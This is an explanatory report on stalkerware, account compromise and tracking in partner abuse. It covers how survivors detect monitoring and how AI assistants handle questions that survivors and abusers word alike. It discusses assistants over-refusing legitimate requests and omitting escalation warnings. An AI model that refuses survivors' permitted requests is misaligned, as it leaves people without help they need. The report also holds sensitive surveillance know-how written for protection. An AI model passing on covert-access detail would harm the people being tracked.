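# Abuse survivors' questions about stalkerware and tracking, and how AI assistants answer them

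## What is technology-facilitated abuse, and what makes a question about it dual-use?

Technology-facilitated abuse (TFA) is the use of phones, accounts, trackers or other technology to monitor, control or harass someone. This report uses the term for abuse by a current or former partner, because abuse by relatives, acquaintances and strangers raises somewhat different problems. A survivor is a person whom a current or former partner abuses or has abused, including someone still in the relationship, and the abuser is that partner. Either of them can ask a question of an AI assistant, a program such as ChatGPT or Claude that replies in ordinary language, and the text is often the only information the assistant has.

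A woman may ask whether anyone can detect a monitoring app on a phone because her former partner keeps appearing at places she has told nobody about. An accurate answer can help her judge whether checking her phone is worth the trouble and how far to trust a check that finds nothing. A man may ask the same question because he has put such an app on his girlfriend's phone, and the same answer can help him judge how likely she is to find it.

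Survivors and abusers may both want concealment. *A Stalker's Paradise* (Freed, Palmer and colleagues, 2018) quotes a survivor who had kept a journal of altercations on her phone until her partner forced her to reveal the password and deleted the journal. Someone in her position has good reason to ask whether an app can stay hidden.

A dual-use question is one whose answer can protect one asker and help another do harm. Which of these happens usually depends on facts that aren't in the question, such as who uses the phone and whether that person has agreed to the app. The balance between protection and harm also varies from question to question. In *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse*, Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues (2026) gathered questions from Reddit and Quora, including one in which someone asked for spyware that works properly on particular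 iPhone models. They flagged it as "potentially adversarial", and it is hard to think of much protective use for the answer. By contrast, explaining how to see which devices are signed in to one's own account is far more useful for protection than for harm. Finding out how many questions fall in between requires examining real ones.

An assistant refuses when it declines to give some or all of the help requested. Over-refusal is refusing a request that the assistant should have answered, and under-refusal is answering one that it should have declined. Applying either term requires judging what the right response was, which for a dual-use question depends on who is asking. The same refusal can be a mistake if the asker is a survivor and correct if the asker is an abuser. An answer that a survivor should get can also fail her by leaving something out. Prakash and colleagues tested four chatbots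 and found that they often gave no warning about how the abuser might react.

### Apps, accounts and what survivors suspect

Stalkerware is software that someone installs on another person's device to monitor them secretly. A dual-use app has a legitimate purpose, such as parental control or finding a phone, but can also be used to monitor a partner. Account compromise is access to someone's account without permission, often through a known password or a device that is still signed in. These can look the same to a survivor, who sees only that her abuser knows where she was or what she wrote. But they require different checks. For example, a search for hidden software will not find a laptop in his study that still receives her messages.

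Freed and colleagues heard 47 accounts of abusers who tracked a phone through its location services, including ordinary functions for finding a lost phone or sharing a location with friends. Fifteen participants suspected that the abuser had "put something" on a device, but someone had confirmed spyware in only three cases, for example by taking the phone to a shop. The lack of confirmation in the other cases is weak evidence that those suspicions were wrong, because most suspicions went untested and none of the participants had used antivirus software or any other tool to look for suspicious apps.

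### The partner as attacker

Ordinary security advice is written to stop a stranger who is somewhere else and can be kept out with a strong password or a new account. Bellini, who writes about intervention programmes for abusive partners, adds that the people who design defences against phishing and fraud think mostly of attackers who want money, and can overlook a partner who wants control.

Freed and colleagues studied what changes when the attacker is a partner. They held 11 focus groups with 39 survivors and interviewed 50 professionals, including case workers, lawyers and police officers, at New York City's Family Justice Centers, where survivors can get legal, housing and other services. Many of the attacks they heard about needed little technical skill. All 39 survivors were women and all but one had stopped living with the abuser, so we can learn more from the study about what women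 recall after leaving than about what happens to men, same-sex couples or people still living with their abuser.

An abuser may already know the victim's passwords. Twenty-eight participants described victims who had shared their passwords as a sign of trust while the relationship was good. Once it turned bad, abusers also used threats or violence to get passwords. Another 26 participants spoke of abusers who "hacked" accounts, usually by guessing a password or using personal knowledge to answer a security question. At least 16 reported that an abuser who shared the home had gone through a phone or computer while its owner wasn't looking.

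The abuser may also own the phone. Twenty participants described abusers who had bought the victim's device, and 27 described abusers who controlled her accounts, often through a shared family phone plan. One survivor asked the phone company to take her number out of her husband's name, but it refused because the number was in his name. Companies ordinarily use proof of ownership to decide who may do what, and here that worked in the abuser's favour. An assistant faces the same difficulty when someone types that the phone is his and he pays for it. That may be true, but it doesn't show whether the person who carries the phone has agreed to anything. In at least ten cases the abuser had given a device to the couple's child, and since he had a legal right to contact the child, the mother could not necessarily take it away.

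Freed and colleagues call this attacker a "UI-bound adversary" (UI stands for user interface), meaning someone who is properly logged in and does harm through the same screens and menus as any other user. Software that watches for break-ins won't detect this, because nobody has broken in. Security features can even help the abuser. A case manager described a client whose abuser had taken over her accounts while the login codes went to a phone number he controlled, so the extra security step kept her out.

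An abusive partner also differs from a stranger in what he may do when he notices that he has lost access to an account. A stranger will probably move on to another victim, but a partner may come to the survivor's door. An increase in an abuser's violence or control is called escalation. In many of the cases that Freed and colleagues heard about, digital harassment began or got worse when the couple separated and the abuser could no longer reach the survivor in person. One lawyer told them of a client who put up with the harassment because she thought that reporting it would put her in more danger.

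For this reason, a survivor and an advocate (a trained worker who supports her) usually do safety planning, which means working out which steps she can take, in what order and at what risk. *Stories from survivors* (Matthews, Woelfer and colleagues, 2017) divides survivors' use of technology into three phases, called physical control, escape and life apart. This division helps explain why security advice that is technically correct can be wrong for a particular survivor. Changing a password is routine for a survivor who lives apart from the abuser, but if she is still preparing to leave, it can alert the abuser to her plans.

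### The range of abuse

Prakash and colleagues listed types of abuse (the form the harm takes) and means (the tool or technique) separately. They drew on earlier research, which included interviews with survivors and studies of forums where people swap ways of spying on a partner. They report 17 types and 28 means, but their printed list has 18 and 29.

| | Group | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| Types | Data and identity | Access to personal data without consent; account compromise; account lockout; deletion of data; exposure of private information; impersonation |
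| | Control of devices and accounts | Device compromise; device destruction; restricted access to smart-home and other connected devices |
| | Surveillance | Live audio or video; monitoring; location tracking |
| | Harassment | By phone; online; unwanted contact; through connected devices in the home; psychological, such as isolation; financial abuse |
| Means | Personal devices | Phones and tablets; computers; connected devices; connected cars; physical inspection |
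| | Login secrets | Passwords and PINs; biometrics; recovery questions |
| | Surveillance tools | Stalkerware; dual-use apps; screen recorders; keyloggers, which record typing; GPS trackers; trackers that plug into a car; tags; hidden cameras; listening devices |
| | Communication | Social media; dating apps; other online services; messaging; email; spoofing, or faking a sender's identity |
| | Shared access | Shared cloud storage; shared phone plan |
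| | Ways of gathering data | Networking tools; reverse-lookup directories; backup recovery tools; routers |

An inventory of this kind lists what researchers have documented, not how common each item is. A keylogger and a password each get one entry, however often abusers use them. The inventory is useful because it pairs types of abuse with the means used, and a single type can involve many means. An abuser who follows a survivor's movements might use an app, a tag in a bag, a car, or a cloud account that the couple once shared. A survivor who asks which app he is using assumes that he is using an app, and she may be wrong.

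Two British cases illustrate this. Refuge, the UK's largest specialist domestic abuse charity, describes a survivor it calls Mina, who left her smartwatch behind when she fled. Her abuser got into the cloud accounts linked to the watch and found her at her emergency accommodation. Searching her phone would not have revealed how. Evans reports in *My ex-partner put spyware on my phone to track my every move* that a phone shop found spyware on another woman's phone. She got rid of it, but her former partner kept turning up.

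### How common it is

Figures on TFA measure very different things. The closest to prevalence, the share of a whole population that has experienced something, come from surveys that include people who have never sought help. In Kenya's 2025–26 health survey, according to The Standard's *Love under watch*, 27 per cent of women who had ever had a husband or partner said that a current or former one had abused them through technology, and 22 per cent said it had happened in the past year. Kahawatungu's *26pc of Kenyan women experience digital gender-based violence, survey shows* explains that "online control", the most common form, includes partners demanding passwords or insisting on reading messages as well as using tracking software, so the figures can't be used to estimate how common stalkerware is. The results also depend on whether women feel able to disclose abuse. Two counties had rates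 of 3 per cent, which The Standard suspects may reflect underreporting as much as a lower rate of abuse.

Other surveys start from people who have already reached a service. In Germany, 175 professionals at women's shelters and counselling centres estimated that technology figured in 51 per cent of their consultations over a four-week period. Schwarzbeck (2026) reports this figure under the headline *Die Hälfte aller gewalttätigen Partner greift auch mit Technik an* ("Half of all violent partners also attack with technology"). That is a different claim, because most violent partners never come up in a consultation and the survey also covered abuse by relatives, friends, neighbours and people at work. *Digital abuse by partners and family members* (2026) notes that the numbers are estimates and that professionals interested in the subject may have been more likely to reply. An undercount is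 more likely, according to the survey report, partly because staff do not always recognise technical means. The ranking of methods may be more informative than the total. The professionals reported abusers signing in to a woman's accounts, using her phone or linking her messaging app to their own computer far more often than they reported Bluetooth trackers or stalkerware, which fits what the New York participants had said eight years earlier.

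Referrals are an even narrower measure. Refuge recorded 967 referrals to its specialist team between April 2025 and March 2026, up from 542 the year before. *Abuse involving smartwatches and rings rising at 'alarming' rate, charity warns*, in The Independent, gives 829 for the calendar year 2025, up from 512. The two periods overlap by nine months, so adding the figures would count some referrals twice. The team also handles economic abuse, which 43 per cent of survivors in the 2025–26 count reported, so the total does not cover technology cases alone. Demand on the team has clearly grown, but abuse may not have grown at the same rate, because a service also gets more referrals when more people know about it.

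Police data need even more caution. Evans obtained records from 18 of the 44 forces in England and Wales and found that coercive control cases involving a GPS device had risen by 1,034 per cent since 2018. She gives no starting number, and a small one can easily produce a rise that large. Police may also have changed how they record these cases, and the figure leaves out the other 26 forces.

Levin (2026), on the University of Maryland's news site, writes that 97 per cent of US domestic violence programmes report helping survivors of technology-facilitated abuse, and credits the National Network to End Domestic Violence (NNEDV), an umbrella organisation. The number matches the one in NNEDV's *A Glimpse From the Field* (2014), a survey of 346 respondents conducted that autumn. It is the share of responding programmes that see such abuse among their clients, whether in a few of them or in nearly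 all, and NNEDV cautioned that the data do not measure prevalence.

NNEDV's *20th Annual Domestic Violence Counts Report* (2026) has more recent figures, but they cover the help programmes offer. Of the 1,707 programmes that took part, 61 per cent had offered support related to technology use during the 12 months to 10 September 2025, and 15 per cent provided it on that day. For help with transport, the shares were 89 and 45 per cent. A programme where no one can check a phone lowers the technology figure, even if many of its clients need that help.

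In its 2014 survey, NNEDV also asked programmes what survivors wanted help with. Seventy-six per cent named general phone safety and privacy, 58 per cent location tracking on phones, and 56 per cent the technology and privacy issues that come with moving away. Survivors mostly wanted to know how the abuser was using technology against them and how to stop it.

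## How alike are the questions that survivors and abusers ask?

Researchers know what abusers ask mainly because some abusers post their questions in public. In *The Tools and Tactics Used in Intimate Partner Surveillance*, Tseng, Bellini and colleagues (2020) studied five open internet forums where people discuss spying on a partner, including forums devoted to infidelity. They coded 750 threads and found that 370 dealt with surveillance of a partner. The share was 78 per cent on one forum, 51 per cent on another and 18 per cent on a third. In about a third of threads, the discussion moved towards more surveillance, so someone who came because they suspected their partner might learn how to spy on them.

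People who post on these forums aren't typical of all abusers. An abuser who already knows his partner's password has little reason to ask strangers for help, and one who monitors her for reasons other than jealousy is unlikely to join an infidelity forum. Posters may also be more open with people they expect to sympathise than with a chatbot, so the threads probably reveal more about motive than an assistant would learn from a one-line question.

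*So-called privacy breeds evil* examines 556 stories of partner surveillance from infidelity forums. Many posters boasted about what they had done, told others how to avoid detection or asked what to do next. The technology was often ordinary. Threads that Tseng and colleagues read mention shared phone plans and a family iPad. Freed and colleagues found that abusers mostly use the same screens and menus as everyone else. A question from an abuser can therefore look like any request for technical support, such as why messages turn up on one of the household's devices and not on another.

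Tseng and colleagues found that keywords were poor at separating surveillance threads from other threads, with an AUC of 0.62. AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen relevant thread above a randomly chosen irrelevant one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Telling abusers from survivors is a different task, and a current AI model takes in far more than keywords. But the low score suggests that people who plan to spy on a partner often describe it in everyday words.

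### Searches, apps and sellers

Someone who doesn't ask a forum may well use a search engine instead. In *Mobile Spyware in Abusive Relationships*, Doerfler presents work from *The Spyware Used in Intimate Partner Violence* (2018), in which Chatterjee and colleagues studied what that person would find. The researchers ran searches that an abuser might run, followed Google's suggested related searches and collected the apps that came up. They identified several hundred apps that a person could use to spy on a partner. Dozens were overt spyware, but most were dual-use.

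Some sellers openly marketed their apps for spying on partners. Doerfler reproduces a page from a company called HelloSpy that offers an app to "Catch Cheating Spouses". Chatterjee and colleagues found that some makers of dual-use apps also encouraged spying on partners, through adverts, blogs and customer support. When the researchers wrote to support staff posing as a wife who wanted to know whether her husband would notice that she was tracking him, only one company objected. According to The Next Web's *domestic abusers are using easily accessible apps*, Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found in 2019 that many stalkerware companies were promoting their software for stalking. Its evidence included the companies' blogs and the pages they had written to attract search traffic.

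The antivirus and anti-spyware tools that Chatterjee and colleagues examined all failed to identify dual-use apps as a threat. *What are “dual-use” apps?* (2022) notes that antivirus apps have since got better at detecting stalkerware, but that dual-use apps remain a concern. Scanners have difficulty because a location-sharing app runs the same code whether a family has agreed to use it or a jealous husband has switched it on. Assistants face a similar difficulty, because an app's name in a question reveals little about who is asking. A survivor may name it because she has just found it on her phone.

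Apps for hiding things are just as hard to classify. *The Many Kinds of Creepware Used for Interpersonal Attacks* (Roundy, Mendelberg and colleagues, 2020) covers apps that people use for harassment, impersonation, hacking and other attacks, as well as stalking. It lists concealment among the attacks, but also describes apps that victims use to defend themselves. An app that hides files might have protected the New York survivor's journal.

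### Three kinds of overlap

Survivors and abusers sometimes use the same words. Either might ask which devices are signed in to an account, or whether the other person gets a notification when location sharing stops. Prakash and colleagues quote a survivor who couldn't reset her passwords because online services relied on a phone number she no longer had. A man trying to get into his former wife's account could describe his problem in almost the same way. Most of the posts that Prakash and colleagues flagged as potentially adversarial had come up in a search for questions like those survivors ask.

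In other questions, one person wants to find what the other wants hidden. A survivor asks how to find a tracker in her car, and an abuser asks whether she would find one. Sometimes the survivor is the one hiding something, as when she asks how to stop sharing her location without his noticing and he asks how to tell whether she has stopped.

Questions about finding stalkerware or a tracker are worded differently from questions about hiding one, so an assistant may correctly guess who is asking. Its answer to a survivor could still help an abuser, because describing what a check can find also gives some idea of what it can miss. How much it helps depends on the level of detail. A survivor can act on a list of places to look, but an abuser who wants to defeat the search needs more detail, which the answer can usually leave out.

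An abuser may also sincerely see himself as the wronged party. Forum members in the study by Tseng and colleagues used infidelity to justify surveillance. *Privacy threats in intimate relationships* (2020) describes a broader tendency to see an unfaithful partner as "a villain who had it coming" rather than as a person whose wishes about privacy have been ignored.

Suppose a man writes, "My wife has been lying to me for months and I can't sleep. How can I find out where she goes?" Even if he is telling the truth and she is having an affair, that doesn't mean she has agreed to let him track her. A survivor could write, "My husband has been threatening me for months and I can't sleep. How can I find out where he is?" Both messages express distress, describe a history of being hurt and ask for another person's location. An assistant couldn't tell them apart by judging honesty, because both people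 may be telling the truth. An assistant that gives more help to people who sound upset will give more to both.

Many people who ask such questions will be neither survivors nor abusers. *Privacy threats in intimate relationships* points out that partners also invade each other's privacy in relationships without abuse, and that some products encourage this. Several period-tracking apps, for example, send alerts to men when their partners are menstruating. A person who asks how to see a partner's viewing history on a shared service may only be curious or suspicious, but the partner still loses some privacy if the assistant explains how.

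### What the text can reveal

An assistant can look at whose device or account a question concerns, but this is less useful when couples share devices and passwords, as Doerfler notes many do. "My phone" suggests someone protecting herself, and "her phone" suggests someone intruding. But two people who share a tablet can both truthfully call it "our iPad", even if one of them uses it to read the other's messages. If a family phone plan is in the abuser's name, the survivor has to ask about someone else's account.

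Questions about children's devices are hard to tell apart for a different reason. A mother may want to know whether a tablet that the father gave their daughter is revealing where she and her daughter now live, while the father may want to know what he can learn from the same tablet. Both could truthfully call it "my daughter's tablet", so the phrase doesn't show which parent is asking.

The wording of a question may also indicate whether the asker wants to protect something or gain access to it. People who want protection tend to ask how to check, remove or lock something, while people who want access tend to ask how to see it or get in. But a survivor may need access too. If her abuser has changed her email password, she has to ask how to get into an account that someone else controls.

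She may also want proof from the abuser's own phone, perhaps because he sent threats from an account he denies having and she fears the police won't believe her. Her reason is protective, but she is asking for access to another person's device. Trying to get in could be dangerous if he noticed, and in many places it would be illegal. An abuser, meanwhile, can describe control as care. "I worry about my girlfriend when she goes out. How can I keep an eye on where she is?" may come from a man whose girlfriend has asked him to look out for her, or from one whose girlfriend is afraid of him.

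Survivors and abusers both ask how to do things secretly, though many people would treat "without her knowing" as the plainest warning sign of abuse. A careful survivor would ask, "How can I check my phone without him noticing?" because the abuse could escalate if he noticed. It helps to consider whether the asker wants to hide what they do on their own phone or their access to someone else's. An assistant can apply this test only if it knows whose phone it is, which is again hard to tell when people share a device.

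A request can be harmful even if it involves no secrecy. In Route Fifty (2019), Nicola Dell of Cornell Tech says that abusers very often monitor victims with parental apps and apps for finding friends, "both with and without their knowledge". A man who asks how to stop his girlfriend turning off location sharing she agreed to may not be hiding anything from her, but she may have agreed because she was afraid to say no.

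### How people judge ambiguous requests

In *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent*, Xu, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked 95 people in an anonymous online survey whether an assistant should answer seven requests where the asker's purpose was uncertain. (LLMs, or large language models, are the systems behind AI assistants.) The researchers told respondents that refusing might turn away ordinary users and that answering might help malicious ones. For each request, respondents could lean towards answering, lean towards refusing, or say they were neutral or unsure.

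| Request | Answer (%) | Unsure (%) | Refuse (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common gaslighting tactics, to check whether someone is manipulating the asker | 49.5 | 37.9 | 12.6 |
| Common scams, to find out whether the asker's parents have fallen for one | 53.7 | 32.6 | 13.7 |
| How a thief in the news carried out a burglary | 47.4 | 29.5 | 23.1 |
| How scammers get personal information, to prevent it | 56.9 | 28.4 | 14.7 |
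| How hackers in the news broke into a website | 23.2 | 42.1 | 34.7 |
| Which pornographic sites to block for a child | 9.5 | 17.9 | 72.6 |
| How someone made a bomb in a school laboratory | 12.6 | 21.1 | 66.3 |

The gaslighting request is the closest to a survivor's question. Gaslighting means making someone doubt her memory or judgement, and a list of tactics could help a person recognise or practise it. About four times as many respondents favoured answering as refusing, though more than a third weren't sure.

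A protective reason didn't always persuade respondents. The parent who wanted to block pornographic sites gave such a reason and met the most opposition. The person who asked about the burglary offered only curiosity, yet nearly half the respondents would have answered. Respondents may have considered what the answer would contain as well as why the person wanted it, but the survey can't confirm this because the requests differ in both subject and stated reason.

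Xu and colleagues didn't ask about phones, trackers or a partner's accounts, so we can't tell from their percentages how people would judge questions about those. The gaslighting request also included a victim's explanation, and respondents might have been warier of the request without it. In a separate item, 66.3 per cent reported that a model had once refused a request they considered legitimate. They were judging their own requests, and an abuser who feels wronged might also consider his or her request legitimate.

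### Requests that are plainly for covert access

If someone asks how to read his girlfriend's messages without her finding out, his request is fairly clear. The account or device belongs to another adult, he wants to get into it, and he wants to hide this from her. Any one of these signals can mislead on its own, but together they describe covert access to another person's messages, and an assistant can recognise that without judging his character. Even if he pays for the phone or she has been unfaithful, working instructions would still give him her messages.

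A survivor could also send a request like this, for instance to copy threats from her husband's phone. She needs help with evidence and her safety. Instructions for secretly getting into his phone could put her in danger, and they would work equally well for an abuser who sent the same text.

Ambiguous requests leave out a fact that would change the effect of the answer. "How do I see where this phone has been?" could come from a survivor checking what her own phone has recorded about her, or from a man holding his girlfriend's phone. If he adds that the phone is hers and that she mustn't find out, the request is no longer ambiguous. "Can someone see where my phone has been without my knowing?" also mentions location and secrecy, but the asker wants to know whether someone could track her.

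## How can a survivor tell whether a phone or an account is being watched?

A check can sometimes show a survivor that her partner can see what is on her phone, for example by turning up a tablet she doesn't recognise on her account. It can rarely rule this out, because some of the ways a partner can see what is on a phone leave nothing on the phone itself.

### What each route leaves behind

NNEDV's *Stalkerware* (2022) explains that almost all stalkerware requires someone to handle the phone during installation. After that it runs without notifying the phone's owner, and the abuser signs in to a website or app on his own device to read her messages or follow her location. NNEDV lists a fast-draining battery, unexplained restarts and jumps in data use as possible signs, but an ageing battery or a new video app can cause similar problems. Prakash and colleagues, two of whom work directly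 with survivors, reject several other supposed signs, including static on calls, strange texts and pop-up adverts, because they haven't found them reliable in practice.

A scan that identifies a stalkerware product is good evidence that a phone is being watched, but a clean scan is much weaker evidence that it isn't, because scanners have missed many apps in tests. Another clue is whether someone has jailbroken an iPhone or rooted an Android phone, which means removing the manufacturer's built-in restrictions. Most stalkerware can't be installed on an iPhone that isn't jailbroken, so a survivor with such a phone has more reason to suspect that someone is watching her accounts. Banking apps usually won't run on a rooted or jailbroken phone, according to Prakash and colleagues, so one that suddenly stops opening is a reason to look further.

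A dual-use app is easier to find, because it usually appears among the phone's other apps and its settings may list who can see the survivor's location. But the list won't show whether anyone has looked, or whether she agreed freely. NNEDV's *Evidence Collection Series*, written for police and lawyers, says this makes misuse of such apps especially hard to prove. Someone has to show both that the app is there and that the abuser used it to get her data without her free consent.

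When a cloud account is shared, a survivor can look for signs of access in the account rather than on the phone. Most phones are tied to an Apple or Google account that may hold copies of photos, contacts and backups. The account's settings list the devices that are signed in, which may include a tablet or laptop that the couple once shared. An unfamiliar device on the list has access to the account, but she can't tell from the list who has used it. Even if she recognizes every device, someone may have signed in on one she thinks of as hers, or picked up her phone while she was asleep.

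Refuge publishes security checklists for Apple and Google accounts. Its *Apple ID security guide* covers linked devices, trusted phone numbers, Family Sharing and Find My Friends. Its *Google account security guide* covers signed-in devices, location sharing, Family Link (Google's parental control service), and the recovery email address and phone number. Whoever controls that email address or phone number may be able to reset the password and get back into the account.

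Message forwarding is easy to overlook. A phone can forward texts to another device on the same account, and an email account can send a copy of everything it receives to a second address. The forwarding settings show where copies go now, but probably don't show which messages were already forwarded. Email forwarding can also continue after a survivor changes her password and signs out every unfamiliar device, so her abuser could still be receiving her mail.

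Monitoring through a family phone plan may leave no trace on a survivor's phone, because the phone company holds the records. An abuser who is named on the plan, or who can persuade the company that he is an authorised user, may be able to see whom she calls and turn on location services, according to NNEDV's *Survivors’ Guide to Phones* (2021). She can ask the company whether location services are active. In the United States, the Safe Connections Act of 2022 lets survivors leave a family plan without a termination fee, as NNEDV's *Securing Devices & Accounts* explains, but an abuser who manages the plan will probably notice that her line is gone.

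### Working back from what he knows

Checking all of these routes in turn would take a long time, and some of the checks could alert the abuser. NNEDV recommends starting with what he seems to know and asking where that information was kept. The survivor writes down each incident, including what he said or did and when. NNEDV adds that this log can also show that his monitoring is getting worse, which may mean she is in more danger.

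If an abuser keeps turning up when a survivor's shift ends, although her hours change every week, he may be getting the rota from a colleague, the scheduling software or an email account he can read. If he appears at three different supermarkets, live location tracking is more likely. NNEDV suggests most of the pairings in this table.

| What he seems to know | Technical routes that would reveal it | Other explanations |
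|---|---|---|
| That she spoke to someone, but not what they said | Call log, phone bill, phone company account | The other person mentioned the call |
| What her messages say | Device linked to her account, forwarding, stalkerware | The recipient showed him; he picked up her phone |
| What she said on a call | Stalkerware | He overheard; the other person told him; a recorder in the room |
| Her working hours | Email, calendar or scheduling software | A colleague told him; she posted them publicly |
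| Where she is, in several unrelated places | Location sharing, a lost-phone feature, tracking through the phone plan | A tracker in her car or bag; a friend's posts |

The most common explanation for what an abuser knows that involves no technology is that a friend or relative told him, sometimes without realising the harm. NNEDV therefore has investigators consider the people around the survivor first, then ordinary apps and accounts, then anything she has posted publicly. They look for spyware only if something remains unexplained. This order makes sense because the earlier checks are easier and mostly don't involve searching a phone that he may be watching.

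The method has limits. NNEDV treats an abuser's knowledge of a private phone call as a sign of stalkerware once the survivor has ruled out eavesdropping and gossip, but he could have learned the same things from a voice recorder hidden in the room. He may also be guessing, or pretending to know more than he does to frighten her. If he keeps quiet about what he has seen, she has nothing to trace back to a source.

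A survivor should use a device the abuser has never handled, such as a library computer or a friend's phone, to read about stalkerware or contact an advocate. NNEDV's *Spyware / Stalkerware Overview* warns that he may be able to see anything she does on a phone with spyware, which would include searching for the spyware. A phone he gave or lent her doesn't count as safe, because he could have set it up to share its location.

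Using a safe device still carries some risk. Refuge's *Guide to securing your Google account* (2021) notes that other devices on an account get a notification each time someone signs in. A survivor who signs in to her usual account on a library computer could send an alert to the tablet she is trying to find. Looking at the device list on her own phone, where she is already signed in, avoids that alert but is riskier if the phone has stalkerware. Which risk is greater depends on the evidence in the log, and an advocate can help her weigh them before she looks.

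### Why common advice fails

People often recommend a virtual private network (VPN), which hides a device's internet address from the websites it visits. A VPN doesn't stop stalkerware, which collects information on the phone itself, and it doesn't sign anyone out of an account. It can still help a survivor who has moved, because her internet address can reveal which town she is in and may appear in the records of an account that her abuser can open. Encrypted messaging has a similar weakness, because it protects a message on its way between phones but not from someone who can see either phone.

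Changing a password is good advice if the survivor does it on the right device and at the right time. If spyware is recording her phone, typing a new password there may reveal it to the abuser. NNEDV suggests using another device and removing unwanted devices from the account before changing the password. If she only removes the devices, he can sign back in with the old password. After changing the password, she can turn on multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code. A physical security key is a strong form of this, though NNEDV cautions against relying on one if he might take it or force her to hand it over.

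Changing a Google password can also send an alert to the connected email address, according to BCSTH, an association of women's shelters and related services in British Columbia. BCSTH advises against using account recovery if a current or former partner can get into the recovery email or phone. A new account opened on a device the partner has never used may be safer. If the couple still live together, the partner may demand the new password.

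A factory reset erases a phone's apps and data and usually removes stalkerware. But a survivor who then restores her apps from a backup may restore the stalkerware too. Prakash and colleagues consider it generally safe to restore photos, videos, contacts and chat history, and identify apps and their data as the danger. NNEDV is stricter about moving to a new phone and advises against copying anything from the old one through a backup, memory card or SIM card. A survivor who follows that advice could lose years of photographs, so she could ask someone with technical training whether her photos can be copied separately.

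On a rooted or jailbroken phone, spyware can sit in the storage that holds the operating system, where an ordinary reset may not remove it. Replacing the phone avoids this problem, but if she connects the new phone to her old cloud account before removing his access, he may be able to see what she does on it too. A reset also doesn't stop monitoring through a signed-in tablet or a shared phone plan, because neither depends on software on her phone.

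### When removing access causes harm

Even after a survivor finds out how an abuser is watching her phone or account, cutting off that access can escalate the abuse. NNEDV warns that an abuser who notices changes may force her to unlock the phone. It also cautions police and lawyers that telling a victim to give up a device or account can increase the violence. None of this guidance includes an estimate of how often such escalation happens.

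Removal can also destroy evidence. A reset wipes the app that would have shown what the abuser was doing, and signing out his tablet may take it off the account's list of devices. NNEDV says that when spyware is likely, one of the safest things a survivor can do is use the phone as though nothing is wrong while she plans and gathers evidence. He goes on watching during that time, and NNEDV acknowledges that some people will feel safer getting rid of the phone straight away.

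For *Legal Evidence of Technology-Facilitated Abuse in Wisconsin*, Stephenson, Gupta and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 people who help survivors with restraining orders, divorces and criminal cases, including advocates, attorneys, a police officer and a judge. Evidence of harassment came up in all 12 interviews and focus groups, evidence of monitoring in seven and evidence of spyware in only two. These counts reflect what people manage to bring to court and are a poor measure of how often abusers use each method. One participant had heard many clients describe an account takeover but said, "I've never seen anyone have documentation of that."

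Someone who reads another person's email may leave hardly any trace, unlike someone who sends harassing texts. Survivors can often show that the abuser was able to watch them, for example with a screenshot of his device on their account, but can't show that he did. Stephenson and colleagues heard of some better evidence. Amazon Alexa logs can show what someone viewed and when, and a car manufacturer confirmed that one abuser had set up alerts for the car's location. The researchers would like location-sharing apps to record every time someone checks another person's location, but they caution that an abuser could also use more detailed logs for surveillance.

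Even good evidence doesn't settle a case, because abusers claim that someone hacked their account or that other people use their phone, and judges often fall back on which person seems more believable. All the participants worked in one state, and the researchers spoke to no survivors directly. The researchers expect many of the same problems elsewhere in the United States, because courts across the country rely on judges to assess credibility.

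Saving evidence carries its own risks. Participants described abusers who deleted material from survivors' phones or made survivors hand over their phones, and warned that an abuser who notices a survivor saving messages might retaliate. Keeping copies in several places helps, but not if one is a cloud account the abuser can open. A friend who keeps copies may have to testify about them. For the same reason, NNEDV advises advocates to show survivors how to collect evidence themselves rather than store it for them. BCSTH's *Safely Preserving Digital Evidence of Technology Facilitated Violence* (2025) adds that posting screenshots online can prompt the abuser to delete or hide the remaining evidence.

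Ordinary protective steps can weaken a case too. Blocking an abuser stops his messages but also cuts off new evidence. However, one participant said that a survivor who doesn't block him may have to explain why to the judge. Many survivors don't plan to go to court, because of the cost or because they distrust the police. They have less reason to put off protective steps to preserve evidence, but they may still want to keep a few dated notes in case they change their minds.

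### From a suspicion to a decision

NNEDV describes a survivor who was looking at a pair of shoes online when her abuser sent her the exact web address and said the shoes would look great on her. Suppose this happens on a Tuesday to Denise, who lives in Wisconsin and left her husband, Carl, four months ago. The rest of Denise's story is invented.

Denise writes down what else Carl has known. He has twice been in the car park at the end of her shift, although her hours change weekly. But he hasn't reacted to anything she has told her sister by phone, including her plan to ask for a restraining order, and she doubts he could have kept quiet about that.

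A colleague could have told Carl about Denise's shifts but not about the shoes. He could have learned about both from her Google account, because her manager emails the rota there and her browser saves its history to it. Stalkerware would also explain both. Carl hasn't mentioned the calls, and he has never held her phone, which she bought after she left. Both facts count slightly against stalkerware, but she copied her apps across from her old phone, so she can't rule it out.

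Denise calls an advocate from her sister's phone, which Carl has never touched. The advocate asks what he would do if he lost access. Denise thinks he would come to her work. She is also moving at the end of the month to an address he doesn't know, and her new landlord is about to email the lease.

They decide that signing in to the account on her sister's phone is too likely to send an alert, so Denise checks the device list on her own phone. It includes a tablet she left at the house, last active on Tuesday evening. Denise and Carl's son uses the tablet when he stays with Carl, but on Tuesday he was with Denise. The recovery phone number is Carl's. The list shows that a device in Carl's house was active on her account that day, and he is the most likely person to have used it, but it doesn't prove that he saw her browsing history.

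If Denise changed her password, Carl would probably find out, and he might be able to reset it with the recovery number. She leaves the account alone for now. She photographs the device list with her sister's phone, because a screenshot on her own might be copied to the account Carl can read. She also uses her sister's phone to open a new email account for emailing the landlord, the advocate and the court, and she asks her manager for the rota on paper.

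In Wisconsin, a restraining order hearing usually takes place about two weeks after someone applies, and the judge has to find that the applicant's claims are more likely true than not. Denise may not have time to get records from Google, so the photograph and her notes may be most of her evidence. Denise and the advocate plan to wait until she has moved. Then, in one sitting, she will remove the tablet, replace the recovery number, change the password, check for forwarding and turn on multi-factor authentication.

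The plan's drawbacks are that Carl can read Denise's ordinary email for another few weeks and may wonder why some of it has stopped. If the lease had already gone to the old account, waiting would protect her much less, and she might need to find somewhere else to live before cutting off his access. If Carl had threatened to kill her, her immediate safety would matter more than the photograph.

### What Carl could learn from the same facts

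Much of this would interest Carl, but some of it would be of little use to him. He could learn that the tablet appears on a list, but he can probably open that list on the tablet himself, and he would lose access if he signed out to remove the tablet from it. He could also learn that password changes trigger alerts, but he would receive those alerts anyway.

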